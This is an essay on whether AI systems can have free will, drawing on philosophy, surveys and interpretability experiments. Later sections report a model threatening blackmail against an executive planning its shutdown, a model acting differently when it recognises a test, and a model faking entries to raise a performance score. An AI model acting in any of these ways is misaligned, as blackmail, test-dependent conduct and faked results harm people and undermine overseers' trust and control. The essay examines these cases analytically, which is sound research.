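Kevin Mitchell, of Trinity College Dublin, also bases free will on biology. According to Closer to Truth's *Mitchell’s Free Agents*, a summary that Mitchell checked in December 2025, he argues that evolution produced real agents from lifeless matter. Nervous systems let animals learn about the world, and later model it and simulate possible actions before choosing one. Mitchell thinks this process is entirely physical and that creatures acted freely in a basic sense before consciousness evolved.

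Henry Potter, whose doctoral work Mitchell supervised, develops the idea that the whole organism causes its actions. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), he uses thermodynamics and systems biology to set out eight criteria that together describe a physical system that can do this. He also argues that an organism's behaviour depends mainly on what things mean to it rather than on the exact chemistry that carries the meaning. For example, a rabbit runs from a fox because the fox means danger.

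The point about meaning is persuasive, but it doesn't obviously require life. It resembles List's idea of causal control, which a machine could also have.

Potter also gives a reason to doubt that self-construction is enough for agency. Some biologists say that organisms purposively control their own development, but Potter thinks the evidence does not support this claim if taken literally. An embryo builds itself more thoroughly than an adult ever will, so if it does not choose how to grow, a system can construct itself without choosing.

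### A bacterium and a language model

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a similar view to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They accept that these models could easily count as agents if having a mind means processing information about the world. But they think this standard is too easy to meet, and they propose three conditions instead.

| Condition | How a bacterium meets it | Why they think a language model falls short |
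|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself | It makes its own parts and membrane | People build and maintain it, and answering a request leaves no trace in its weights |
| Normativity: its own needs make some outcomes good or bad for it | Sugar sustains it and poisons damage it | Developers choose the measure of error, and failure does not threaten its existence |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It swims towards sugar and absorbs it | It responds to a prompt, though it can then steer itself partly by rereading its own output |

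The third condition separates acting from benefiting. When a nurse looks after a patient, the patient benefits, but the nurse is the one acting. Barandiaran and Almendros think tools and planning methods bring language models closer to meeting this condition, without making them the source of their own goals.

Part of their case depends on a model's weights staying fixed. But Fan and colleagues' model made lasting changes to a copy of its weights, and some agents train every night on their own experience. These systems are partly products of their own activity, though the updates don't keep their hardware running.

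Barandiaran and Almendros do not require metabolism, however. They think people also have a mental identity, made up of habits that sustain one another. Someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher tries to write a good article, and writing it strengthens the habits that make them a philosopher. "We shape ourselves as behaving systems by acting," they write, referring to how activity changes the brain. A machine might do something similar if it acted on a lasting set of commitments, detected when its conduct threatened them, and revised itself to protect them. It would then be hard to deny that the machine chooses just because it has no metabolism.

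### What self-maintenance adds

The strongest reason to care about self-maintenance is that it gives a system something to lose. Suppose a delivery robot must find its own charging points and repair its own joints, and permanently loses its memory if its battery runs flat. Some outcomes then threaten the robot's existence, whether or not anyone is watching its deliveries. An observer could say that a charging point is good for the robot in roughly the sense that sugar is good for a bacterium.

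But the threat of a flat battery does not make the robot any better at comparing two routes. If the robot could already predict where each route led and pick one for a reason, the threat gives it another reason but does not change how it chooses. A robot that lacked these abilities would not gain them from the threat.

People can also choose without maintaining themselves or trying to. A patient who depends on a ventilator for every breath can still decide which book a visitor should read aloud. A hunger striker acts against their body's needs. Farnsworth might reply that the patient's cells are still rebuilding themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros might reply that the hunger striker is protecting a political identity. Both replies are fair, but the rebuilding of cells plays no direct part in the choice of book, and the second reply allows values to take the place of bodily survival.

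Farnsworth leaves open the possibility of a synthetic robot that meets his condition. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann described programs that copy themselves, though a person has to write the first one and the programs cannot assemble physical parts. If engineers solved the assembly problem and built a robot that could mine ore and make more robots, the thousandth robot would come from other robots, as a foal comes from a mare. But if it had exactly the same structure as the first, it would be odd to say that only the thousandth could choose. The copied defender raised the same difficulty for Räz.

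Life is therefore one way for a system to have something at stake, and the only way we know of for certain. The arguments that choosing requires life are weaker, because they mostly concern where an agent's goals and parts came from.

### Choosing without feeling

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "consciousness". Information is access-conscious if a system can use it widely, for example in reasoning and in reporting what it knows. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn. A person who books a train without access to the departure times is guessing, so some kind of access matters to choosing well. It is harder to say why the traveller must also have felt experience.

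List holds that consciousness in the second sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, could act on its aims and control what it does. Conversely, a being might have experiences but be unable to do anything about them. List also thinks that companies can have free will, because social scientists explain companies' actions by their aims and options. A company can decide to close a factory, though it presumably has no experiences.

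These cases establish less than they seem to, because free will as List defines it may still require consciousness. His definition doesn't mention experience, but it requires beliefs and desires, and some philosophers think that only a conscious being can have them. List acknowledges that if they are right, consciousness is necessary for free will. He sets the possibility aside because he prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions. This sensibly separates the definition of free will from the question of whether beliefs and desires require consciousness, but it leaves that question unanswered.

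List's own example of the sleepwalker raises a similar doubt. Sleepwalkers can open doors and avoid furniture, yet we do not hold them responsible for harm they cause. List can explain this by saying that their ordinary intentions are not in control, but someone else might say that this is because sleepwalkers are not properly conscious. In people, consciousness and control usually fail together, so we cannot use such cases to work out which one matters.

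The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, whom List mentions as linking free will to consciousness, argued in 2022 that only what exists intrinsically, or for itself, can truly cause anything. They rely on integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole. Suppose each of two units, A and B, copies the other's previous state. Cutting either connection would reduce the pair's influence over its own next state, so the theory treats the pair as a very simple whole. If A affects B but B never affects A, the theory treats them as two separate parts.

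On this view, when a person makes a decision, the conscious whole causes the action, not its separate nerve cells. The circuits of an ordinary computer have very little of this integration, whatever program they run. Such a computer could therefore reproduce every step of a person's deliberation without deciding anything.

Tononi and colleagues give a reason why consciousness should affect what a system can cause, which List's critics often fail to do. But the reason depends on a disputed theory and on an unusual view of causes. We say that a storm delayed a train without supposing that the storm exists for itself. Tononi and colleagues could answer that the storm's parts really caused the delay, but then they would be using "cause" in a different sense from List, whose test is whether the action would have happened without the intention. The verdict on a machine would also change if an engineer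 moved the same program to a chip with enough feedback among its parts, even if the machine still weighed the same reasons and gave the same answers. Tse's theory had a similar result when an engineer replaced the agent's number generator.

### Caring about one's goals

A critique of List by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), links consciousness to self-revision. It distinguishes three levels:

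1. **Functional autonomy:** the system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without a person guiding it from moment to moment.
2. **Strong free will:** it can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values.
3. **Moral responsibility:** it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so that it can answer for what it does.

According to the critique, List's conditions describe only the first level. To reach the second, a system must have values, meaning that things must matter to it. This requires experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. The critique places all present AI systems at the first level. It also warns that if we call such systems free, developers can escape blame by saying the system made the decision.

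That warning is a weak objection to List, because he separates free will from moral responsibility, and developers can share the blame for what an agent chooses to do. The critique's claim that List treats descriptions of agents as merely convenient summaries is also wrong, because he argues that intentions cause actions.

The second level captures an important difference, since a trainee taxi driver can give up the licence itself, whereas the delivery robot can only change its route. The phrase "ultimate goals" needs care, though, because if the trainee gives up the licence for the sake of the family, the family was the more important goal all along, and the trainee had no higher goal to judge it by. Farnsworth's levels of will end the same way, since something outside the agent has to supply the highest one. A better requirement is that an agent can use any of its values to question any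 other, as the woman from the cult did with honesty and obedience.

Whether this requires feeling is less clear. In the earlier example, the train-booking agent dropped its preference for the company's tickets because it judged that preference dishonest, so it used one goal to revise another. According to the critique, neither goal would count as a value, because the agent did not care about either.

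The best support for this answer comes from Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*. They suggest that free agents must be able to care about what they choose, and that caring requires the ability to feel satisfaction when things go well and disappointment when they go badly. They draw on the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who describes caring partly by what it does. A person's cares motivate many of their other desires, and the person wants to keep those cares. Someone who cares about children in Sudan will be sad to hear bad news about them.

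A machine could in principle do much of this job without feeling anything. It could keep the children's welfare as a lasting aim, attend to bad news about them, and resist changes that would make it drop the aim, but it would not feel the sadness. Nahmias and colleagues find it implausible that anything would really matter to such a machine. But it could still compare ways of helping the children and act on the best one. Feeling is therefore more plausibly necessary for caring, and perhaps for deserving blame, than for choosing.

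### When people say a robot is free

The 2026 critique also appeals to experiments on people's judgments. In one by Joshua Shepherd, which Nahmias and colleagues describe, participants read about a robot called Sal who looks and acts just like a human. Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants tended to judge Sal free and responsible when told that such robots feel pain and emotions, and tended not to when told that the robots have no conscious experience.

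Nahmias and colleagues followed this up with two online studies of undergraduates at Georgia State University. The first had 324 participants after exclusions. Each read about either humans or humanlike robots doing the same things, such as shivering and putting on gloves, or freeing a dog's paw from a grate. Some descriptions said the robots learned from experience, and others said programmers had given them all the knowledge they needed. Participants then rated statements about free will, emotions and other capacities on a seven-point scale. They rated the robots lower than the humans on every capacity, and the robots' averages were near the middle of the scale. Participants who thought the robots had conscious experiences also thought the robots had more free will.

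That last result is only a correlation, so in the second study, the 278 participants were told whether the robots in the story were conscious. Those who read about conscious robots rated their free will higher, but only by about a third of a point, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Ratings for moral responsibility did not differ significantly. A statistical analysis suggested that emotions accounted for the link between consciousness and free will. The more participants thought a robot could feel emotions, including guilt and pride, the more free will they gave it, whereas thinking it could experience sounds or smells made no separate difference.

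The analysis does not establish that beliefs about emotion caused the judgements about freedom, because the researchers varied only the robots' consciousness and measured the beliefs and judgements afterwards. Some participants may have decided that the robots were free and then assumed that they could feel guilt. Another group read about robots whose experiences had no effect on their behaviour, and judged them much like the other conscious robots. If this group understood the story, they counted consciousness towards free will even though it had no effect on what the robots did, but Nahmias and colleagues suspect that they misunderstood it.

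Whether the robots learned or came fully programmed made no difference in either study. This is weak evidence against the view that self-revision makes a system free. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that participants may have kept thinking of robots as programmed whatever the story said. The learning in the story was also limited to things like picking up a new language, and no robot questioned its goals.

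A smaller study found that people do not think of present machines as free. In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) presented 25 people in Spain with two versions of a story about a man called John in a self-driving car. In one, John did not touch the steering wheel, and Astobiza asked whether the car acted freely. In the other, John touched it, and Astobiza asked whether John acted freely. Every participant answered both questions, and they attributed free will more readily to John. The study used a small convenience sample recruited online, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks. It also doesn't show what participants thought the car lacked, since John is alive and conscious and differs from a car in many other ways.

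Participants in such studies may use "conscious" to mean awake, aware and in control, as Sytsma and Snater (2021) argue people ordinarily do in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*. If so, we would expect them to think a conscious robot has more free will. This objection applies less to the second study by Nahmias and colleagues than to one that only asked about consciousness, because the story specified that the robots felt pain and emotions. But participants may still have thought the unfeeling robots were less in control.

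People may also describe a robot as wanting or deciding something without believing that it has a mind. For example, someone who says that a satnav "wants" them to turn left is probably not claiming that it has an inner life. Datteri (2025) calls for more attention to the difference between attributing mental states to robots and believing that those states are real.

Surveys are good evidence about what "free will" means to the people who answer them, which matters when a philosopher claims to be defending the ordinary idea. If most people reserve the phrase for beings that can feel, a company that advertised its booking agent as having free will would mislead many customers, even if the agent met all of List's conditions. But participants in these experiments learned from the story whether the robots were conscious, and nobody can look up the answer for a real machine. Survey answers also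 can't determine whether an agent without feelings is able to compare two trains and take the one it prefers.

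## Do present AI systems meet the conditions for choosing?

Whether an agent can take the train it prefers depends on whether it has preferences and whether they settle what it does. List turns the three conditions for free will into questions about the best explanation of a system's behaviour. For the train-booking agent, they are:

1. **Intentional agency:** does the best explanation of its bookings mention goals, such as getting the traveller to town by noon, and beliefs about the trains?
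2. **Alternative possibilities:** does that explanation treat the 9:10 and the 10:40 as options open to the agent?
3. **Causal control:** do the agent's goals and beliefs make the difference to which train it books?

As with a person, the last question has two parts. The first is whether the agent would have booked the 9:10 without intending to, and the second is whether the same intention would lead to the same booking in similar circumstances. Suppose the agent writes "I'll take the 9:10" and then clicks whichever train is at the top of the page. While the 9:10 is at the top, its intention seems to control the booking. But if the website lists another train first, the agent books that one instead, so the answer to the second part is no.

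List takes the method from Daniel Dennett, who counted anything as an agent if people could predict it well by treating it as one. But for List, being able to explain a system well as an agent is only evidence that it is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. So whether a system has goals is a fact that people can get wrong.

Christian List attributes free will to a system only if explaining it as a chooser is clearly better than explaining it without choice. The chess program fails this test because a rule that leads from each position to the next explains its play equally well. People meet it because nobody has a workable explanation of their behaviour that leaves out goals. List thinks an AI system could also meet it if the system were so complex that nobody could, in practice, explain it without goals.

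But which explanations are practicable depends on the investigators. With better tools, they might one day explain a language model without mentioning goals, and it would be odd if inventing those tools took away the model's free will. List can reply that the tools would change only the evidence about whether the model has free will. If so, researchers have reason to look inside these systems, where they might find states that work as goals or a mechanism that makes talk of goals unnecessary.

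### Two early verdicts

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies the three conditions to the Minecraft agent Voyager and an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either system's behaviour is to say that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela extends this conclusion to current agents built on language models.

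Suppose Voyager makes a stone pickaxe and then goes looking for iron. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 assigns probabilities to words could not say why. "It wants a better tool and has worked out that it needs iron" explains the search and also predicts that Voyager will stop once it has enough. But the researchers set Voyager's overall goal in a standing instruction, so this explanation partly describes text that people wrote. Martela's drone is hypothetical, so it adds little evidence about present systems.

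List is more cautious and sets out criteria without claiming that any current system meets them. Martela says that these agents have "functional" free will but not necessarily "physical" free will, which would require intentions to alter physical chains of causes. List rejects this distinction because it makes the functional kind sound inferior. He seems right, because if people can be free without their intentions interfering with physics, a machine's inability to interfere with physics doesn't count against its freedom.

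The university's article suggests that moral responsibility may pass from developers to AI agents. Martela qualifies this in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, comparing an AI system to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to teach it not to attack people, but the owner is still responsible. Martela says we can likewise blame a drone, while its developer is mainly responsible.

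In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave moral dilemmas to four language models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus. Porter described a self-driving car that had to sacrifice either its passenger or two pedestrians. Each model rated the outcomes from −100 to +100 and picked one. Porter then made the passenger the model's mother, and gradually added pedestrians to see when the decision changed. Porter concluded that the models could weigh reasons and adjust to new information, and so had a degree of the free will that compatibilists describe.

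Adjusting to reasons is relevant, but this is weak evidence of it. A spreadsheet that multiplied the number of pedestrians by a fixed value would also change its answer at some point. None of the models has a mother, so they were answering as characters in a story. And the ratings that a model writes down may not be what produced its decision. (Porter also set the temperature to zero to make the outputs fully determined, which, as Thinking Machines Lab later found, is not always enough.)

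### Changing a plan and watching the output

Researchers can test causal control more directly by altering a model's internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a more readable network to imitate much of Haiku's internal calculation. This network is made up of "features", many of which become active for something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit". They used the features to form hypotheses about how Haiku produced an answer, then tested these by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

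In one test, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to find a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit".

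They then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, Haiku ended the line with the inserted word and wrote a sensible sentence leading up to it. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

These experiments correspond closely to the two parts of List's test. Suppressing the plan shows what happens without it, and inserting it into other poems shows whether it has the same effect in different circumstances. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because their method missed some plans. They also say the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the requests they have tried.

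Other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models, whose weights anyone can download, with mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three, they detected information about the coming rhyme at the line break, with a stronger signal in larger models. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. Changing the activity at the line break had almost no effect on the others, which kept using the rhyme word in the first line as they generated text. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) likewise reports that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of the open models in its tests.

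Some open models do plan in other ways. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that altering rhyme features in models with 8 and 14 billion weights changed the words before the rhyme by more than random sampling normally does. It had no such effect in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning over a shorter span in 23 models. Pushing a model towards a particular noun also changed the article before it, since a noun like "owl" needs "an" rather than "a".

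A good couplet does not by itself show that a model planned the rhyme, because two models could write the same lines even if a plan controlled the words in only one of them. This is a problem for any version of List's test that relies only on outward behaviour. Ma and Rui's results also show that a model can contain information about what it will write without using that information to write it.

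### Swapping one concept for another

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that covers more than rhymes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers find a pattern of internal activity that tends to make the model produce that word, either immediately or later. They can then replace one word's pattern with another's and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. Here are some of the results:

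| Task | Pattern replaced | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" with "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends with "night" | "fight" with "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Choose A or B, after a previous choice of A had a "happy" result | "repeat" with "switch" | A | B |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" with "French" | Spanish | French |
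| Continue the same passage | "Spanish" with "French" | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The choice between A and B is closest to the kind of choosing at issue here. The request mentioned both repeating and switching, but just before the answer, only the strategy that suited the last result was strongly active. Swapping the strategies reversed the choice, whether the last result was "happy" or "sad". The researchers also tried swaps like "spider" and "ant" on 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new middle step in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

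In the last row of the table, changing the "Spanish" pattern made no difference, even though the model needs to register that the passage is Spanish in order to continue it in Spanish. The researchers compare such tasks to things people do without deliberate attention. When they removed the most active of these word patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. Whether a model has causal control may therefore depend on the task. Just as a person may choose a destination without choosing each step of the walk, a model could have control when it picks a strategy but not when it continues a sentence.

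Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks matter. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an open model.

The swaps show that certain internal states control what a model does. To meet List's conditions, those states also have to work as beliefs and goals, so even a perfect result would not show that a system chooses. For example, an engineer could change the value a chess program gives a bishop, and its moves would change predictably. List would still deny that the program has free will, because a simpler explanation of its moves is available.

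### Beliefs, options and lasting goals

A belief can guide many different actions. Someone who believes that the 9:10 train has no ramp may book another train, warn a friend or complain to the company. A language model might have no such beliefs and only produce words that statistically fit the request, which would explain why it sometimes gives inconsistent answers to different users. List replies that accurate information about the world helps a model predict text, so training may produce states that work as beliefs even though nobody designed them. To support this, List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units in language models that tracked places and dates regardless of how the text was worded.

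In a further test using the swapping method, the model correctly named France's capital, language and continent. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in its internal state, it gave China's instead. The same state was therefore guiding all three answers, as a belief about which country was under discussion would. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. These results support the view that some states in models work as beliefs, but the many failures suggest that models store other information differently.

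List thinks that the second condition, alternative possibilities, comes with the first. When we explain an action by an agent's goals, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them in some way, and took one as a result. Haiku's couplet roughly fits this pattern, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before one prevailed. A language model also scores every word in its vocabulary each time it writes "the", but nobody would say that it considers thousands of options. The couplet is a better example because the candidates were ways of completing a task, and the one that prevailed affected how the model went about it. An incompatibilist will still object that, given the model's exact state, only one candidate could have prevailed.

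Goals are harder to establish than beliefs. A model's goal of ending a line with "rabbit" lasts for one line. An agent can choose a train without having lifelong ambitions, but a goal that disappears whenever circumstances change slightly explains very little of what the agent does.

It is difficult to identify a model's goals from its behaviour alone. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on treating the situation as a test, and not only on a lasting commitment to behaving well. The intervention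 may also have disrupted its judgement in other ways, so the result does not prove that the unaltered model would blackmail anyone in a real case.

Another experiment gives better evidence that a goal can carry over from one situation to another. The researchers trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on ethical principles, but not on how to behave in the task itself. Afterwards, it behaved dishonestly less often even when nobody interrupted it. Patterns for "honest" and "integrity" were now active during the tasks, and removing the patterns that the training had introduced largely undid the improvement.

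People chose the value in that experiment, but it could still have affected what the model did. The more serious doubt is how far such values extend. Anthropic also describes Claude Opus 4.6 editing a file to make a system's performance score look better, when the task was to improve the system. A pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false entries. If the model was pursuing a high score, that would easily explain the edit, but then it had the wrong goal for the task, and honesty did not override that goal. On this evidence, present models have goals that explain their behaviour within a task, and some trained values that carry over unreliably to other tasks.

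### What a model can report about itself

List does not require a chooser to know how it chooses. Self-knowledge matters more for ownership as Fischer and Ravizza define it, which requires agents to base their view of themselves on evidence. A model's self-knowledge also affects how far we can trust its explanation of a choice.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear failure of self-report when they asked Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95 and, when asked how it got there, described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Internally, however, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined that it must end in 5, and the two together gave 95. The model had learned to explain addition by a different method from the one it used. The ratings from Porter's models could likewise be plausible explanations with little connection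 to the decision.

Models can report some of their states more accurately. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". Replacing that pattern with the one for "rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". In another test, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its internal activity. They inserted the pattern for a word such as "lightning" while the model was reading the question, and in most trials it named that word.

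The second test does not show that a model can tell whether anyone has interfered with it. When the researchers began the model's reply for it with a statement that it had detected a planted thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", though they had not planted a thought. The pattern for "elephant" was already active while the model read the question. So when a reply begins this way, the word the model gives is not reliable evidence that a thought was planted.

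Writing the beginning of a model's reply also lets us examine whether the model treats those words as its own. The researchers report that when they wrote an opening that went against the model's preferences, a pattern for "but" became active. When the model played a character other than Claude, patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" appeared at the start of each turn. The researchers trace this self-monitoring to the later stage of training, when a model that predicts all kinds of text learns to write as a particular assistant.

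These patterns may mean only that the text was unlike what the model usually writes. Disowning a remark requires noticing that it doesn't fit with what one would say, but it also requires more than that. To go further, the model would have to act on the mismatch, for example by withdrawing a booking that someone else had written into its reply.

### Acting when prompted

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should regard AI systems as taking part in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage, rather than as acting on their own. List accepts that many systems do nothing until someone gives them a task, but compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is inactive part of the time. An AI system's task can also last a long time, as with List's imagined drone, which watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody described to it in advance.

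List is right that waiting for a request does not prevent a system from choosing. Taxi drivers also wait for passengers to name a destination, and then choose the route. Nyholm's point about supervision is stronger, because a person who can correct or stop the system shares responsibility for what it does. But drivers still choose the route even though a passenger can tell them to turn round.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which software kept agents going in repeated cycles without giving them a task. The agents all fell into loops of planning and reflecting on their plans, and what they did varied with the underlying model. None tried to continue beyond the end of its session or asked for more capabilities. The study attributes the behaviour mainly to training on human-written text, not to self-awareness. So an agent can set its own tasks, although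 in these runs a person still had to start the software and keep it running.

### Playing a character

Critics can also say that any goals belong to a character the model is playing. The same network can write lines for Hamlet and for a booking clerk without having either character's goals. This is a reasonable objection to treating everything a model writes as a statement of its aims, and it applies to Porter's story about the model's mother.

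The objection that a model is only playing a character has less force when the character can act. An actor who plays a pickpocket does not want the other actor's wallet, but if he takes wallets from the audience and spends the money, staying in character is no excuse. Likewise, when a model playing a clerk has access to a real booking site, the clerk's goals determine which train the traveller gets. Those goals then explain actual behaviour, even if the network could have written something else.

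The objection still raises a problem about stability. If one sentence from a user can replace the clerk with a character who wants the traveller to miss the train, then "getting the traveller there by noon" describes the current instructions better than the system. Employees also change their goals when a manager gives them new work, but most would refuse some instructions, and we learn something about their own values from what they refuse. The same test would help with models, because we have more reason to attribute a goal to the system if it persists when the character changes.

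### Is a useful explanation enough?

According to *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), "agent" may be only a convenient metaphor that suits marketing departments and user interface designers. List answers that the same system can have true descriptions at different levels. We can describe a computer as electric currents in a chip or as a program sorting a list, and software engineers need the second description.

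This shows that a higher-level explanation can be true, but not that every useful one is. For centuries, people explained suction pumps by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. This correctly predicted that water would follow the piston upwards, but failed for heights above about ten metres. Air pressure explained both the usual success and the failure. An explanation that mentions goals also needs to be tested in cases it was not designed for. The experiments with planned words are a valuable test of this kind because they could have shown that the supposed plan made no difference, as Ma and Rui found in most of their models.

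Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the test overlooks what moral responsibility requires. On this view, a responsible agent must make commitments, treat its actions as its own, and have states that are meaningful in themselves, unlike the lines on a map, which have meaning only because people interpret them. Keshet holds that a language model meets none of these conditions, because a mapping from inputs to output probabilities completely describes its operation.

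Keshet is right that a random draw does not make an output a choice. But a complete description at one level does not rule out goals at another, since a complete physical description of a brain would not show that people have no reasons for what they do. The experiment with A and B counts against Keshet's claim that reasons do not guide a model's outputs, at least if a reason can be a state that represents how the last choice turned out and affects the next one.

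The point about commitments is stronger. Someone who promises to book the 9:10 accepts that other people can complain if they don't. A model can write the same promise without having anything in it that would count as accepting this. But Keshet is describing the kind of free will that responsibility requires, and List separates free will from responsibility, so a system could fail Keshet's test and pass List's.

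### A narrower idea of an agent

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier criticised a very broad definition of "agent" by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They count any system that initiates a change in its surroundings as an agent, and accept that this includes earthquakes. For van Lier, an agent is something that things can be *up to*. The philosopher Helen Steward explains this by saying that agents settle what happens. For example, an animal has to eat, but it settles when it eats and which way it goes to find food.

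Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's idea that people have a personal style, which lets others predict roughly, but not exactly, what they will do. An agent in this sense follows stable patterns, which depend on the kind of system it is, its history and its surroundings, but it can always depart from them. A language model arguably fits this description, because its probabilities are fairly stable and a random draw can select a word other than the most likely one. But a loaded die also has a stable pattern with exceptions. The important requirement is that the agent itself settles what happens, and the random draw does not help meet it.

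Van Lier asks whether a language model can decide not to respond, whether training on a large body of text is enough to give it a personal history, and whether the agent includes the hardware, but does not reach a verdict. List's answer to the last question is that free will belongs to the whole system rather than the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person rather than a brain.

Newer systems help with the other two questions. Fan and colleagues' model could withdraw an edit to its weights instead of submitting it. This is a limited way to decide not to act, since the researchers provided both options and specified when to use each. Agents that keep notes have a record of their own actions, which is closer to a personal history than training text that someone else selected.

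Van Lier also argued that a model does not produce meaningful text alone, because a user has to write the request, check the result and ask for corrections. That fairly described how people used chatbots in 2023, but it applies less well to Voyager, which proposed its own tasks and checked its own results. Van Lier's comparison with laboratories that design and carry out their own experiments still applies to many present agents. Such a laboratory works independently, but only within the range of its equipment and with a largely fixed method, so we could describe it either as autonomous or as automated at a higher level.

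### Do fixed weights count against choice?

If choosing required a system to revise its weights while running, most present agents, including Wang and colleagues' Voyager, would not meet the condition.

But a plan can be part of the model's current activity. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", they changed that activity without changing any weights, and the rest of the line changed too. New information in the context, such as the lack of a ramp on the 9:10, can also change the activity and therefore the output. Fixed weights would be an obstacle to choosing if they made the system respond in the same way whatever it learned about its options, but they don't.

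Fixed weights matter more for what happens after a choice. Martela's comparison with a dog depends on the dog being able to learn from being told off. Criticising a model with fixed weights may improve its behaviour for the rest of the session, but has no later effect unless the agent keeps a note of the criticism or the developer uses it in training. The model also cannot build a character through its own repeated acts, as Aristotle thought people do.

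Suppose a traveller complains that the agent did not mention a cheaper ticket. The agent may accept the complaint, find the cheaper fare and mention such fares for the rest of the conversation. That could be a choice, made for a reason the traveller supplied. But if the agent keeps no notes, the next traveller will have to make the same complaint.
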